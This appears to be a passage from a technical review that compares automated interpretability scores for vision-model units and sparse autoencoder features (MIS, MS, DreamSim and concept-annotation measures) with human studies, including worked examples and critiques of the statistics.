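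*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) separates concepts without using a similarity score, by splitting a unit according to which units in the previous layer activate it. If dogs, violins and oceans activate a neuron through different inputs, the method creates three subunits and gives each one the connections that matter most for its concept. The subunits always add up to the original activation, so the network's output doesn't change, whereas an SAE only approximates the activation. The paper reports that the subunits are at least as monosemantic as those from competing methods. Because the splitting procedure never compares images, a score such as the MIS could serve as an independent check on its results.

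## Where automated scores and people diverge

The MIS has a correlation of 0.80 with human scores for single units, and people agree with the MS on roughly two-thirds of random pairs. Noise in the human answers accounts for some of the disagreement. Studying the rest could show researchers which kinds of unit a score tends to misjudge, so that they can check those units by hand.

### The wrong kind of likeness

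Two photographs can be similar because both show dogs, or because their colours and layout match. Tuning on NIGHTS adjusted DreamSim to measure similarity between images within a category. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a human study from May 2026, suggests that broad categories matter more than similarity within a category to whether people understand a unit.

The study compares six vision transformers: two supervised classifiers trained on labelled images (ViT-S and ViT-B) and four foundation models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). The researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of each model. They then took one image from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three SAE units that contributed most to a classifier's prediction for that image, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different units per model.

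Participants saw a unit's feature visualisation, its nine strongest images and heatmaps of where the unit was active in them. They then either clicked on a new image or wrote a description, which gave three measures:

- Localizability is how well people can click on the part of a new image where the unit is active.
- Plausibility is how well a written description matches crops of the unit's strongest images, according to CLIP.
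- Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit are, according to a sentence encoder.

A click scores 0 at the least active spot in the image, 50 where the activation equals the image's average, and 100 at the most active spot. Between these points, the score depends on how the spot's activation ranks. If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel that outranks 85% of all pixels scores 75, because it ranks halfway between the average and the top. The researchers treat 50 as chance, but random clicks on this image would average 40 because most of its pixels are below average.

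The researchers recruited about 440 people through the study recruitment site Prolific and analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. The table gives the median for each measure and the average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
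| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is about the same size as the four foundation models, beat all of them on the first three measures. To find out why, the study compared these results with other properties of the models, including how well each model's own embeddings agree with people about which images are alike. This agreement was measured on THINGS, NIGHTS and a dataset called Levels, which has separate triplets for broad and fine distinctions.

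| Property of the model | Correlation with localizability | With plausibility | With agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people on THINGS (broad) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Matches people on Levels (broad) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Matches people on Levels (fine) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Matches people on NIGHTS (fine) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

The correlations with THINGS are statistically significant and the others are not, but all of them are based on only six models. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.09 to 0.98, and the one for −0.41 runs from −0.92 to 0.60. These intervals overlap, so the study can't establish that broad similarity predicts interpretability better than fine similarity does. The researchers also tested about ten properties against three measures, so a few significant results are likely by chance. Training with category labels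 might explain the pattern by itself, if it both improves a model's match with THINGS and makes its units clearer.

The paper calls these Spearman correlations, but a Spearman correlation across six models without ties can't be 0.84 or 0.85 (the nearest possible values are 0.83 and 0.89). They are probably Pearson correlations, which one or two models with extreme scores can largely determine.

The study bears only indirectly on DreamSim, because it compares the models that people judged, not the functions used to score units. If clear units tend to group images by broad category, DreamSim may underrate them, since tuning on NIGHTS lowered encoders' agreement with people on THINGS.

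DreamSim might rate two dogs as only moderately alike, but it will usually still rate another dog as closer to them than a boat. Because the MIS depends on differences between similarities, the unit then gets a smaller margin, but the program still makes the right choice. DreamSim also predicted human scores for single units better than LPIPS or DISTS did. Underrated similarities affect coherence scores more, because those scores use the similarities directly. Researchers could measure the effect by tuning DreamSim's encoders on THINGS instead and checking which version better predicts the human scores in IMI.

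### Comparing whole images

DreamSim and DINOv2 represent each whole photograph with a single embedding, but a unit may respond to only a small part of the photograph.

In an example from *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the researchers used CLIP to compare two descriptions of a unit with the images that activated it most strongly. With full images, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312, although the researchers thought the more specific description fitted the unit better. With crops around the most active spot, "stingray" scored 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290. But cropping changed each model's median score by at most 0.006, so comparing whole images may be good enough for ranking models even if it misleads researchers about particular units.

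*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matched SAE units to concepts that people had labelled in photographs. The four images that most strongly activated the unit matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one of them showed no ball. A set of units matched to birds with orange upperparts was also active for birds with orange underparts.

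If a unit responds strongly to a set of tennis photographs, a similarity function would probably rate them as alike whether the unit is detecting balls, rackets or courts. A high score would correctly reflect the images' shared theme, but a researcher who named the unit "ball" couldn't tell from the score whether that name was right.

Comparing whole images can also make a clear unit look unclear. The two units in the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues responded to branches and water in photographs of birds. Most participants worked this out with the help of activation values printed on each part of the image, although one thought the first unit might respond to the bird's habitat or size. An encoder that gives most weight to the birds could rate a gull and a sparrow on similar branches as less alike than two gulls in different places. This is hypothetical, because the paper doesn't give separate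 MS values for these two units.

The problem may be worst for the units that people find easiest. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* measured locality, which is how far a unit's activity concentrates in a small part of the image. For a heatmap *x* with *n* pixels, the formula is

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

Here ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, H is 1 if only one is active, about 0.59 if two are equally active and 0 if all four are equally active. A model's average locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The first two were the strongest results in the study.

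The locality values and the correct answers for the clicks came from the same heatmaps, which could inflate the first correlation. When the researchers rescored the clicks with heatmaps from another method, the new ranking of the models correlated at 0.71 with the original. The correlation with agreement is harder to dismiss because the researchers calculated agreement from the written descriptions alone.

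If a unit is active in only a small area of a photograph, an embedding of the whole photograph includes a lot of content that is irrelevant to the unit. The participants in IMI also saw whole photographs without heatmaps, so this content could distract them too. The MIS may therefore predict their answers well but still underrate units that people could understand with a heatmap.

Cropping images to the active area, as SemanticLens does, is the obvious remedy for coherence scores. It is harder to apply to the MIS because the weakly activating query image may have no active area.

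People can be misled in a similar way. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's units but did worst at clicking on the right place for them. This may be because the images for each unit looked alike, so people thought they understood the unit without knowing which part of the images mattered. Such units would also have high coherence scores. Calculating the MS of the study's units would test this.

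### Using only the strongest images

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) write that interpretability "breaks down dramatically" when the two-choice test uses less extreme query images. The MIS, an automated score, also falls, so it matches people in showing that the task is harder.

A researcher may wrongly take a high standard score, whether from an automated metric or from people, as evidence that people understand everything a unit responds to.

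A standard MIS uses the 200 images that activate a unit most strongly, out of about a million. If the unit is active on 1% of the million, the score covers only 2% of the images that activate it. A polysemantic unit can therefore look monosemantic if one of its concepts produces stronger activations than the others.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for 500 photographs of cats, 0.5 for 500 photographs of cars and 0 for everything else. Two cats or two cars have a similarity of 0.6, and a cat and a car have a similarity of 0.1. The scores would treat this invented unit very differently:

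- The Interpretability Index and SemanticLens clarity use at most 30 images, which would all show cats. Both scores would be 0.6, the same as for a pure cat unit.
- The MS gives full weight to pairs of cats, half weight to mixed pairs and a quarter weight to pairs of cars. It would be about 0.38.
- The standard MIS would use only cats as its positive images and strong queries. If the typical margin were 0.5 and α divides the margin, the score would be about 0.96.

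If half of the strong queries in the MIS showed cars instead, with a margin of 0.15, the average probability on those car tasks would be 0.72 and the unit's score would fall to 0.84. Milder queries can therefore reveal a second concept that the standard score does not detect.

Choosing milder queries by percentile doesn't work for very sparse units. Among a million photographs, the image at the 98th percentile ranks about 20,000th. If a unit is active on only 1,000 of the photographs, its activation at that rank is zero and the task has no correct answer. For SAE units, it would make more sense to choose queries by activation level, as Paulo and Belrose did for text.

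The clicking task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* probably comes closer to testing a unit's ordinary behaviour. The study selected units for their importance to 559 randomly drawn images. If the task used these images, as the design suggests, its queries weren't limited to the top of each unit's activation range. A similar set of images would suit a version of the MIS that measures how well people can predict a unit's typical behaviour.

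### When the judge resembles the model

A similarity function that uses a neural network may respond to the same image features as the model it evaluates. Suppose a vision model has a unit for a faint texture that people don't notice, and the similarity function's encoder, which had similar training, also responds to this texture. The encoder will rate the unit's images as similar, but people will see nothing in common. A less closely related encoder might rate the images as dissimilar, as people would.

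Similarity metrics often overlap with the models they evaluate. As Zimmermann and colleagues explain, DreamSim's encoders include networks with CLIP-style training, and two of the nine models with human scores are also CLIP models. Pach's group used one CLIP model to evaluate the units of another. The Tversky score has the most overlap, since it compares images by the activations of the SAE it is evaluating.

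There is little sign so far that judges inflate the scores of models related to them. Among the nine models with human scores, the CLIP vision transformer has the lowest average MIS and the CLIP ResNet-50 has the second-highest. If DreamSim strongly inflated the scores of related models, both should be near the top. In Pach's user study, CLIP embeddings matched people's judgements about as often as DINOv2 embeddings did, even though many of the units came from CLIP.

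*Capability ≠ Interpretability* tests more directly whether encoders favour their own units by scoring the same written descriptions with several encoders. SigLIP's units ranked last for plausibility even when SigLIP did the scoring. CLIP's units ranked third with CLIP as the scorer and fifth with BLIP, which could be a small sign of favouritism or a difference between scorers. These scores compare text with images, so the result may not apply to comparisons between photographs.

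None of these checks rules out errors on particular units. The researchers suggest that foundation models might be harder to understand because they develop "superhuman" features, which help with a task but make little sense to people. If so, another foundation model may be a poor judge of whether people can understand these features. A useful test would be to score the same units with several unrelated encoders and show people the units whose scores differ most.

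Chiaburu and colleagues used a different judge for each model: an ordinary vision transformer for DINOv2, SigLIP for the vision transformer, and DINOv2 for SigLIP. This avoids having a model judge itself, but encoders differ in how similar they rate unrelated photographs, so a difference between two models' scores may come from their judges. Scoring every model with every judge would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the judge.

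The MIS may also share a flaw with the human test, which is that people can beat chance without informative positive images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* repeated the two-choice test but replaced the positive images with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates the unit. People who needed the positive images would have scored about 50%, but 62 people were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, and 46 people were right 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32. They could presumably rule out the query that resembled the negative images.

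This could change how two models compare. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the original study, at 83% against 80%. But it is only 23 percentage points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. Subtracting the baseline may correct too much, since people who have good positive images may rely less on the negative ones.

The MIS also uses negative images, so it probably has the same bias. A high correlation with human scores can't reveal this bias, because those scores come from the same test. The control is easy to automate. Researchers could replace the positive images with middle-ranked ones, recalculate the MIS and report both values.

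### Disagreement with other yardsticks

Klotz and colleagues compared the scores with different measures of interpretability, using concepts that people had labelled in two sets of photographs, CUB (312 attributes of birds) and COCO (80 kinds of object in everyday scenes). They trained four types of SAE, each in six sizes, on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2.

Their first measure, MATCHScore, compares the images that activate a unit with the images that have a given label. Any activation above zero counts, so weak activations matter as much as strong ones. The measure uses the F₁ score, which combines precision (the share of activating images that have the label) and recall (the share of labelled images that activate the unit):

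$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 photographs are labeled "giraffe", and a unit is active on 80 photographs, including 60 of the giraffes. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F₁ score is about 0.67. Because an SAE may split one concept across several units, another version of the measure allows a set of up to three units per label.

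A unit can match a label for the wrong reason, as the tennis example shows. The researchers therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a street with and without a car. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes. They then calculated

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Each Δ is the average change in whether the units matched to the added or removed concept are active. If removing giraffes from 100 photographs switches the giraffe unit off in 70 of them and on in 5, Δ*rem* is −0.65. Since these edits add nothing, the TAPAScore is 0.65. A unit that responds to tennis in general would score poorly for "sports ball", because it would stay active after an edit removed the ball.

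MATCHScore was clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations than for trained SAEs, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. The average MS changed little, so it seems to be poor evidence that an SAE has learned human concepts.

Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the MS wasn't designed to rate a whole SAE, and an average could hide a few excellent units in the trained ones. Images that activate a random direction in CLIP's embeddings may also be alike, because the embeddings already place similar images together. This would fit Benson and colleagues' result with random dictionaries. But random activations should score close to the dataset's average similarity, so the small gap between them and the trained SAEs is harder to explain, although the baseline on CUB may be high because every photograph shows a bird.

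The labels are an imperfect substitute for human judgement too. A unit that detects something nobody labelled can't match any label, and some of the labels are wrong. For instance, one photograph of a bird with a striped breast lacked the "striped" label. The two new measures also don't always agree. Across SAEs, their correlation was positive for birds, but for everyday scenes it was near zero with sets of units and negative with single units. So disagreement with one of these measures isn't enough to discredit a similarity score.

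Chiaburu and colleagues compared the MS with their description-based score and with measures of an SAE's reconstruction and structure. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and none included the MS or the description-based score. Across the 27 pairs of averages in the paper, these two scores have a Pearson correlation of about −0.33, which could easily be due to chance.

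The paper's MS values are so low almost certainly because the researchers didn't use the published version of the formula. Both the formula printed in the appendix and the shortcut for calculating it match the earlier preprint's version.

Besides rising with the number of active units, the MS values in the paper follow two other patterns:

- For every SAE type and vision model, the MS is highest on CUB, where every photograph shows a bird.
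- For every SAE type and dataset, the MS is highest for the vision transformer, followed by DINOv2 and then SigLIP. Each of these models had a different judge.

Each pattern has a likely explanation unrelated to whether people understand the units. The paper is therefore good evidence that calculating the MS this way can give misleading results, but weak evidence against the published formula.

The same problem probably explains why, for DINOv2's last layer on CUB, the original neurons had a higher average MS than the SAE units (0.060 against 0.050) but a lower description-based score (0.28 against 0.35). The neurons' average MS was between 0.060 and 0.061 in all four layers the researchers tested, as we would expect if it mainly reflects the average similarity of the dataset's images.

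The description-based score depends on what the patches show, since shuffling the captions between patches lowered it from 0.35 to about −0.01. But the language model did better than people on both units in the survey, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. The score may therefore make a unit look clearer than people would find it.

An older result concerns a different kind of explanation, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's decision. The title of a 2021 workshop paper by Felix Biessmann and Dionysius Refiano states that quality metrics with and without humans "are not correlated". Their automated measures used a classifier's predictions rather than image similarity, so the result doesn't contradict the MIS's agreement with human scores.
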